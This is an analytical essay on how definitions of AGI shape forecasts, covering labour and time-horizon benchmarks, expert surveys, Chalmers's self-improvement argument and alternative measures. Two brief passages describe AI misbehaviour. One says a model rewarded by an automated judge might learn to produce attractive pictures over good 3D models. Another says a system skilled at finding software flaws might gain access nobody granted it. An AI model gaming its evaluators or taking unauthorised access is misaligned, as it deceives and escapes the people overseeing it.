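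Although all this work is digital, it lacks the quick and reliable score that a chess program gets. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed only 6.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software. If developers used such a judge to reward a system in training, the system might learn to make attractive pictures instead of good 3D models.

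The projects are also less open-ended than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that even high scores on this index and two similar benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Completing 41 per cent of these projects therefore doesn't mean an AI can do 41 per cent of remote work.

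Models seem to do much worse when they have to find the relevant facts themselves. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers long assignments in 11 fields. According to Under30CEO, the best model completed only 12 per cent of the work. In one finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the fictional purchase of a snack company. The tasks and marking differ too much from those of the Remote Labor Index for a close comparison, but the result fits the idea that open tasks are harder for machines.

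Scores on tasks in ordinary office software depend heavily on whether unfinished tasks earn credit. When OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, appeared in June 2026, the best model fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes a task, and 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit.

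Research is even harder to score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the outcome fits the other evidence, since an agent can check whether a program runs more easily than whether an experiment answers the question.

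### Time horizons and reliability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Most of the tasks involve software, and each task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. The model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes people four hours.

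METR estimated that, on its original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Newer models have longer horizons, but these figures show how much the horizon depends on the reliability required.

The two horizons are so far apart because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

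odds of success = (h/t)^k

where k determines how steeply it falls. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 hours 49 minutes is about 10.7 times 27 minutes. So 10.7^k must equal 4, which makes k about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length then divides the odds by 1.5. The model would have about a 71 per cent chance with a one-hour task and a 30 per cent chance with a 20-hour one. For 99 per cent reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. That is too far from the middle of the curve to take literally, but it is a good reason not to read "4 hours 49 minutes" as the length of task that someone can safely hand over.

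The gap also suggests that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. If a model made fatal mistakes at the same steady rate in every task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure is 27 minutes, which suggests that the model fails at some short tasks for reasons other than length and succeeds at some surprisingly long ones.

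On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people is a useful measure of its difficulty for models within a field such as programming, but a poor one across many kinds of work.

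How reliable a model needs to be depends partly on how long it takes to check the result. A programmer who can test a piece of software in a minute gains a lot from a model that succeeds half the time at five-hour jobs. A law firm that has to reread 2,000 files to find out whether the model missed something may gain very little, even if the model is right 80 per cent of the time.

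## How the forecast date depends on the definition

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both forecasts failed, but the size of the error can be measured only for the first.

No chess program of 1968 could have beaten a master, let alone the champion, so there was no need to argue about what "champion" meant. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the forecast and 29 years after its deadline. That match wasn't for the title, but this hardly affects the judgment of whether the forecast was right. Moravec's forecast of computer speed was also easy to check because he named a number of instructions per second and a price.

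Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do was easy to reject at its 1985 deadline. No machine could nurse a patient or mend a roof, and one such job is enough to refute the claim. It is much harder to say what would have made the forecast true, because Simon didn't specify whether one machine had to do every job or each job could have its own, whether the machine had to be as cheap as the man, or how skilled a man it had to match. Machines failed on every reading in 1985, but the choice of reading matters more as they improve, because they could satisfy one decades before another.

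### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about a similar target since 2016, with more careful wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

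For both questions, respondents had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Neither question requires a general machine, because a large enough collection of narrow systems, each with its own task, would satisfy both.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each outcome.

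| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Eight years of progress in AI, including the arrival of ChatGPT, brought the forecast date for AI doing every task 19 years closer. But in every survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by at least 56 years.

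The answers also look inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Differences between respondents probably don't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions to respondents at random. The gap isn't an accident of one year either, since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, already found it among 352 researchers.

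Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

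The second difference could matter a great deal. Someone who has just thought of a job that will be hard to automate, perhaps a midwife's, will find it hard to give an early date for all jobs, while someone who reads "every task" may picture many ordinary tasks and never consider the difficult ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a pattern in the 2023 answers that fits this explanation. Many respondents were almost certain that machines would be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, and many others were almost certain that they wouldn't. Opinions about tasks were less sharply divided.

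Respondents may also think that a job involves more than its tasks. A shop manager, for example, has to notice what needs doing and decide what can wait. Strictly, "every task" includes noticing and deciding, but a respondent may take "task" to mean something with instructions and a clear end. That reading would make the two answers consistent, but the earlier date would then be for something much less than Simon's "any work".

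### The same definition asked in two ways

The form of the question can also change the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts gave all its respondents the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. It asked half of them in which year the chance of achieving it would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half how likely it was within a fixed number of years. The first half's median answer was a 50 per cent chance in 20 years. The second half's was a 30 per cent chance in 20 years and a 50 per cent chance in 40 years.

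AI Impacts combines the answers to these two versions, which is reasonable because they concern the same event. Adamczewski argues that the questions about tasks and occupations also describe what is in principle the same event, so he combines those answers too. His result is a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He also combines them because readers have mostly seen the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

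A combined figure makes that kind of selection harder. But if respondents took the two questions to mean different things, 2073 isn't their forecast for either. Adamczewski acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". Publishing both dates with the exact questions seems safer.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median field would reach that level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. This favours the earlier date, though the last field could take far longer than the median one.

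The December 2024 survey brought both dates closer and narrowed the gap between them, but Portfolio reports that the gap is still unexplained. Because the definitions hadn't changed, the five-year shift for tasks presumably reflects new beliefs about AI or a change in who answered. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Portfolio suggests that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds participants. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 forecast doesn't reflect anything models achieved in 2025 or 2026.

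### Two questions about general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and a more demanding one about the "first general AI system". Each question lists the tests that the system must pass.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test |
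| Knowledge | Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with everyday knowledge | Score highly on questions from many fields of expertise |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car with a robot, following instructions |
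| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four tests of the weaker question, which are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Both questions also require a single system, not several specialised ones joined together. According to the text in software designer Andy Matuschak's notes, the system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. The Metaculus questions are therefore stricter than AI Impacts' in ruling out a collection of narrow systems, but much easier in another respect, because four tests are a tiny part of "every task".

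Forecasts on the weaker question have moved later, even though models have improved greatly. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was October 2026, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2025 to May 2029. By July 2026, the median was nearly two years later.

The most likely explanation is the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Passing also requires someone to organise the test and a developer to enter a system that will pretend to be human, although developers usually train their models to say that they are machines. If this explanation is right, the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone holds a contest, which has little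 to do with general intelligence.

### How much the model car explains

The stronger question's median is just over four years later. Both the robot and the longer, harsher conversation test could contribute to this gap. The tests of knowledge and programming probably explain very little of it, since the leading models already do well at tests like these.

Adding the robot's model car test could delay the forecast date even if forecasters gave the same date for it as for the Turing test. Suppose each test has a 50 per cent chance of being passed by 2030, and passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing the other. The chance of both being passed by 2030 is 25 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, each test would need about a 71 per cent chance of being passed. That might take until 2032, so adding the robot test would delay the forecast by two years.

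Assembling a model car is also easier for a robot than most housework in some ways, because the box contains a fixed set of parts, the instructions show where each part goes, and the robot has to succeed only once. But it takes finer finger control than folding a towel. Forecasters also know that the question may be settled without a demonstration. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, gives three ways to settle it: a demonstration of all the abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts.

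The robot requirement probably accounts for a good part of the four-year gap, but the two medians can't show how much. Metaculus could measure this by asking the same forecasters to date the stronger question with and without the model car. The difference between their two dates would be the effect of the physical task.

### A date with a condition attached

Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasts, was 2047.

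The 2050 date is when AGI has an even chance of having arrived, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80 per cent. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Their overall estimate would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reached 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, some time after 2050. Comparing 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 without allowing for this condition makes the institute's 2050 forecast look more optimistic than it is.

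The question is also about whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not whether it does. The institute can settle this by counting votes, but the forecast date then includes the time experts take to be convinced. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, describes a correction to one of the institute's reports. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The report had presented this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario. But someone who was sure that exactly 23 per cent would choose the scenario would give it no chance of winning a majority.

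The institute's date is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts'. Machines that did every task better than human workers would presumably also do every non-physical occupation better, and the institute's definition excludes physical jobs such as nursing and roofing. The institute's target should therefore be reached first, but its median date is eight years later, even before allowing for the condition. The 90th percentile and the need for agreement may explain some of the difference. The word "occupation" may have had the same effect as in AI Impacts' surveys, or the institute's experts may expect slower progress.

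### How much of the spread comes from the definition

Suppose someone says "AGI" without defining it, and a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to mean Metaculus's weaker definition, its stronger one or the Forecasting Research Institute's. As an illustration, suppose also that the dates under these three definitions have means of 2028, 2032 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years.

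The total variance is the sum of two parts:

variance of the date = average variance within each definition + variance of the mean dates

The first part of the variance is 5², or 25. For the second part, the three mean dates average about 2036.7 and differ from that average by −8.7, −4.7 and +13.3 years. The average of the squares of these differences is about 91.6. The total variance is therefore 116.6, which gives an overall standard deviation of about 10.8 years. Not knowing the definition accounts for 91.6/116.6, or 79 per cent, of the variance. If the speaker said which definition they meant, the listener's uncertainty would fall from 10.8 years to 5, even if neither of them learned anything about AI.

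The 79 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions. Most of it comes from including the third definition. With only the first two, the definition would account for 4 of 29 units of variance, or 14 per cent. The share also falls as each date becomes more uncertain. It would be 48 per cent if the standard deviation within each definition were 10 years instead of 5, and 19 per cent if it were 20 years. The larger standard deviations are more realistic for some groups. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for every task ran from a 20 per cent chance by 2031 to an 80 per cent chance by 2110.

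A more basic problem with applying the calculation to real forecasts is that it treats the whole difference between 2032 and 2050 as an effect of the definition, but volunteers on a website gave the first date and a panel of experts gave the second. If the volunteers generally expect faster progress than the experts do, that disagreement explains part of the 18 years.

### Disagreements about the facts

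Experts disagree widely even when they use the same definition. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, the middle 70 per cent of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. In each of the first three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

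Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers another group of forecasters, who answered a question that used AI Impacts' definition. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 per cent expected this by 2040. Most said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Their median date is 12 years earlier than the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. Both groups were given the same definition, so it can't explain the gap unless they interpreted it differently. They may have, since Epoch AI says only that the definition "seemingly" includes robotics.

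Some of the public disagreement between AI leaders is also about facts. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports what three of them said that January. Demis Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. His definition requires every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Yann LeCun said language models would never lead to human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

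Hassabis could agree with Amodei about software developers and still say that AGI was years away, because AGI as he defines it requires much more. LeCun and Amodei disagree about how far language models can go, and agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't settle that. Amodei's first claim doesn't mention AGI, so anyone can check it in January 2027 without defining the term, though they may disagree about what counts as "all".

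The best way to separate disagreement about the definition from disagreement about AI is to ask every forecaster for a date under every definition. Suppose Priya expects machines to match people at all cognitive tasks by 2029 and at physical tasks too by 2045, while Tom expects 2031 and 2047. If Priya uses "AGI" to mean the first milestone and Tom uses it to mean the second, their AGI forecasts are 2029 and 2047. The difference in definition accounts for 16 of the 18 years between them, and their different beliefs about AI account for the other 2.

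The same method can also show when two people only appear to agree. Suppose Tom instead says 2045 for cognitive tasks alone and 2061 if physical tasks are included. If he now uses "AGI" to mean only cognitive tasks, and Priya includes physical ones, both will forecast AGI in 2045, although they disagree by 16 years about when a machine will be able to do both kinds of task.

When researchers can't ask everyone every question, they can give different definitions to random groups, as AI Impacts does. Any large difference between the groups must then come from the questions, including their order and instructions as well as the definition. Researchers can also hold the evidence fixed and vary only the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by several kinds of definition, using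 evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on learning efficiency or a profile of human abilities, and it couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so others might reach different verdicts, but the differences between his verdicts could not come from different beliefs about what the systems had done.

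Stating a definition helps only if it is precise. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Given this definition, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The researchers were judging the same systems, but the definition didn't specify how many tasks made "a wide range", so each of them had to decide.

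## What can be forecast without an agreed definition

Forecasting when AGI will arrive may seem pointless if researchers who look at the same systems can't agree on whether it already exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has often met this objection. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes three AI scientists who raised it when asked for a date. One of them, Pat Hayes, said the question had no answer because he didn't consider the common notion of human-level intelligence meaningful.

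The objection can also serve to dismiss everything companies promise and critics fear from AGI:

1. Nobody has defined AGI well enough for people to agree on whether a given system is one.
2. A forecast says something only if people could agree afterwards on whether it came true.
3. So a forecast of AGI says nothing.
4. Warnings and promises about AGI depend on such forecasts.
5. So they are empty.

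The second premise is too strong, because a vague forecast can still clearly fail, as Simon's 1965 forecast did. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a warning can be about a specific event. Someone who warns that machines will soon replace most translators doesn't need to say whether those machines are AGI.

Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that AGI is far away. A vague term makes the date more uncertain, but that uncertainty includes early dates as well as late ones. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to mean any of three definitions, and the chances that a machine will meet them by 2030 are 60, 30 and 3 per cent. The chance that what the speaker calls "AGI" will exist by then is the average, 31 per cent. Someone who stops worrying about 2030 because AGI is ill-defined is acting as if the speaker could only mean the strictest definition.

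### Working definitions

MIRI replied that people often do useful work on something before they can define it. Mathematicians used the square root of −1 for about two centuries before they understood what it meant. Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1930s without agreeing on which cars count as self-driving. In 1995 a car called Navlab drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. In 2005 robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course using only the coordinates of the route. By 2013 Google's car had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still handled snow and difficult merges poorly.

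This shows that research can advance without a definition, but not necessarily that a forecast can be useful without one. A 1990 forecast that self-driving cars would exist by 2010 would have been right if Navlab counted and wrong if the car had to manage without any help. This ambiguity did limited harm because engineers could measure how often a car crashed or got stuck, and they broadly agreed on which cars were better. The comparison with cars is less reassuring if "AGI" covers several quantities that people weight differently.

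MIRI's working definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is close to Legg and Hutter's but also takes account of the resources an agent uses. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) offers four tests for AGI, in apparent order of increasing difficulty: a 30-minute Turing test with sound and pictures, the coffee test, earning a university degree by attending classes as a robot, and the employment test. The employment test, which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed, requires machines to be able to do economically important jobs. The article favours this test for now, and suggests using the exams that people take to enter each occupation. It says this is somewhat unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all.

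A precise test makes a forecast easy to check, but it may test the wrong thing. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Newell, Shaw and Simon had been more careful in 1958, when they wrote that there might be some trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. They saw no sign of one, but Deep Blue's search later came close to being such a trick.

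### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Good also made the best-known argument for drastic consequences. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers noticed that this seems to require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to do without it by using two capacities, G and H:

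1. People can build a system with more of capacity G than they have, and every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
2. Large enough increases in G also bring increases in H, some capacity that people care about.
3. So, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

G might be programming ability, for example, and H some particular kind of reasoning. If each generation of systems is 10 per cent better at programming than the one that built it, G grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, G will never be more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the systems themselves, though he thinks small gains in ability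 could equally lead to bigger ones. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that Chalmers and others who defend the idea rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

Chalmers's version answers the complaint that "intelligence" is undefined, but "proportionate" makes sense only if ability has a scale where percentages are meaningful. Chalmers accepts that this kind of argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. It can fail on a logarithmic scale, for example, because steady percentage gains become equal steps, and each step is a smaller share of the total than the last. He therefore requires a scale that fits people's intuitions about ability, which brings back some of the vagueness he had removed.

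He also gives only a vague date, since by "before long" he means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over half. His main conclusion is conditional, and he thinks the most likely reason it would fail is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

Whether the second premise is true is a factual question, since a machine might become a far better programmer without getting any better at settling wars. Chalmers replies that it wouldn't need to, as long as it could build another machine that was good at settling wars. That is a weaker requirement, but it still depends on some abilities going together.

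### Five abilities and one date

Forecasts also depend on whether abilities improve together. Suppose a definition of AGI requires five abilities, and each has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the required level by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all five will do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If either all five reach the required level or none does, the chance is 70 per cent.

The truth is probably between these extremes. The next table is based on the assumptions that the uncertainty about each ability's progress follows a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

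| Correlation between abilities' progress | Chance of all five by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 48% |
| 1 | 70% |

Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves the chance of AGI slightly below one half. If progress in one ability came at the expense of another, the chance could be lower than 17 per cent, and in principle zero. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the definition and on the prospects of each ability but still give very different chances of AGI.

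Language models' test scores tend to rise and fall together, which is why a single factor, like the g factor in people, summarises them well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79, and benchmarks meant to resemble paid work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

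There are exceptions. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04, though it may be based on as few as five models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, much smaller dimension that is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at tasks requiring many actions but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

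A forecaster can't simply look up 0.73 in the table of chances, because the studies compare models with one another, while the table is about surprises in progress, such as whether memory also advances faster than expected when mathematics does. Differences in release date also inflate some of the correlations, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, and the studies leave out movement. New ways of training on text might speed up mathematics, programming and legal work together but do much less for a robot's grip. If four of the five abilities always succeeded or failed together and movement was independent of them, the chance of all five would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent.

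### Effects that need only some abilities

Abilities that improve at the same rate can still arrive at different times. If two scores each rise by 10 points a year, and one is now at 80 and the other at 20, they will reach 100 six years apart. The chance of having every ability by a given date is also no higher than the chance of having the least likely one. If four abilities each have a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five can't exceed 20 per cent, however closely they are linked.

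If AGI means matching people at everything they can do, it arrives only when machines match them at the last remaining ability. Suppose, for illustration, that machines match people at programming and mathematics in 2027, at judging which experiments are worth doing in 2030, at remembering months of work in 2032, at dealing with colleagues in 2034 and at handling objects in 2045. AGI in this broadest sense would arrive in 2045. But an office job that needs everything except handling objects could be automated from 2034, and AI research might need only the first three abilities, in which case it could be automated from 2032.

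The rule also applies within a job. If a machine can do 19 of an accountant's 20 tasks, the employer still needs somebody for the last one, though perhaps fewer people overall. Progress in one ability can also bring forward the date of another. Machines that did AI research well, for example, might solve the problem of handling objects long before 2045. A definition that includes physical work may therefore give a misleadingly late date for the events people worry about most.

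### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the opposite advice in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They think AGI will have neither property, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

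One reason they give is that electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. However clever a system is, a hospital can refuse to let it run experiments on patients.

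Some researchers think no definition can connect a system's properties with its effects. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, but whether a system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on what society permits, so nobody can find out by testing the system in a laboratory. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to apply, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. Results can also be misleading, because a future language model might play superhuman chess simply by downloading a chess program.

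Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the label "AGI" adds little. A firm deciding whether to use a system would learn more from a trial on its own work than from the developer calling it AGI. Their distinction between capability and power is less reassuring than they suggest, because it holds only while human controls work. A system good at finding software flaws might gain access that nobody chose to give it.

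Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can use its own system as soon as it works, without waiting for other industries to reorganise. They expect the need for real-world data, the cost of computing and researchers' habit of following fashion to limit how much this speeds up progress. But they accept that they may be wrong, and that systems which improve themselves could bring sudden changes. They recommend early warning of such systems, and point out that definitions of AGI don't provide it, because AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other.

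Their best-known opponents care about the same event. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, members of that group say they expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. The two sides disagree about what limits research once machines do most of it, and they could investigate this without agreeing on what AGI means.

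### Whether AGI is a useful goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. They argue that the shared word gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are trying to build. It also makes claims hard to refute, because nobody has specified what would count against them, and it hides choices about values. Someone who defines AGI by economic value, for instance, has already decided that money matters more than other benefits.

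They also warn of "generality debt". A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, but somebody will have to do that work later. They list eight meanings of "generality" in the literature, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its ability to handle data it hasn't seen before.

They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider range of people choose them. Their example is neural networks, which most researchers neglected for decades while industry invested in programs built from experts' rules. A field with several goals is less likely to neglect a useful approach in this way.

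Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out improving the definition of AGI instead of abandoning it. They argue against this because people value AGI mainly as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully someone defines it. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". But people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this goal is no better defined than AGI. It becomes testable only when somebody names the people and the benefit, such as fewer missed tumours among a hospital's patients.

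The case for specific goals is strong, but people still need forecasts, just as residents who oppose a new motorway want to know when it will open.

### What to forecast instead

Forecasters can predict things that people already measure instead of predicting AGI. The main candidates are a list of named abilities, the length of the tasks a system can complete, the share of paid work it can do, and the share of AI research that machines do.

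| Target | Who measures it | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Named abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 scored 57% across ten abilities (2025) |
| Task length | METR | Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (2026) |
| Share of paid work | Center for AI Safety, with its Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of 240 freelance projects (November 2026) |
| Share of AI research | AI companies, for their own work | Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) |

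The list of abilities is the most useful of these for showing what is missing. A forecaster can estimate a date for each ability, then work out when different effects become possible. The total is less informative, and the 57 per cent figure is out of date.

Task length gives forecasters a single number to extrapolate, but results are nearing the limit of what the tests can measure. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so checking a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks will require new tests. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and completing long ones doesn't imply that a system can complete equally long tasks in law or housework.

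The share of paid work done by machines is closest to what most people want to know, but nobody measures it directly. The Remote Labor Index covers only self-contained digital projects. Measuring the full share would also be difficult because prices fall when machines take over. Suppose a firm spends £50,000 a year on bookkeeping and £50,000 on visiting clients, until a machine does all the bookkeeping for £500. Machines then do half the firm's work if it is valued at the old prices, but 1 per cent at the new ones. The kinds of work people are paid for change too, so a forecast should fix both the work and the prices, for example by using the jobs and wages of 2025.

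The share of AI research done by machines is the measure most directly relevant to self-improvement and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's figure was below 1 per cent in February 2026, but its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

Even an accurate figure for the share of research work done by machines wouldn't show how much faster research was going. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would finish ten times as fast, as long as the remaining work didn't grow. To test Chalmers's first premise, researchers would have to measure whether each improved system shortens the time needed to build the next one.
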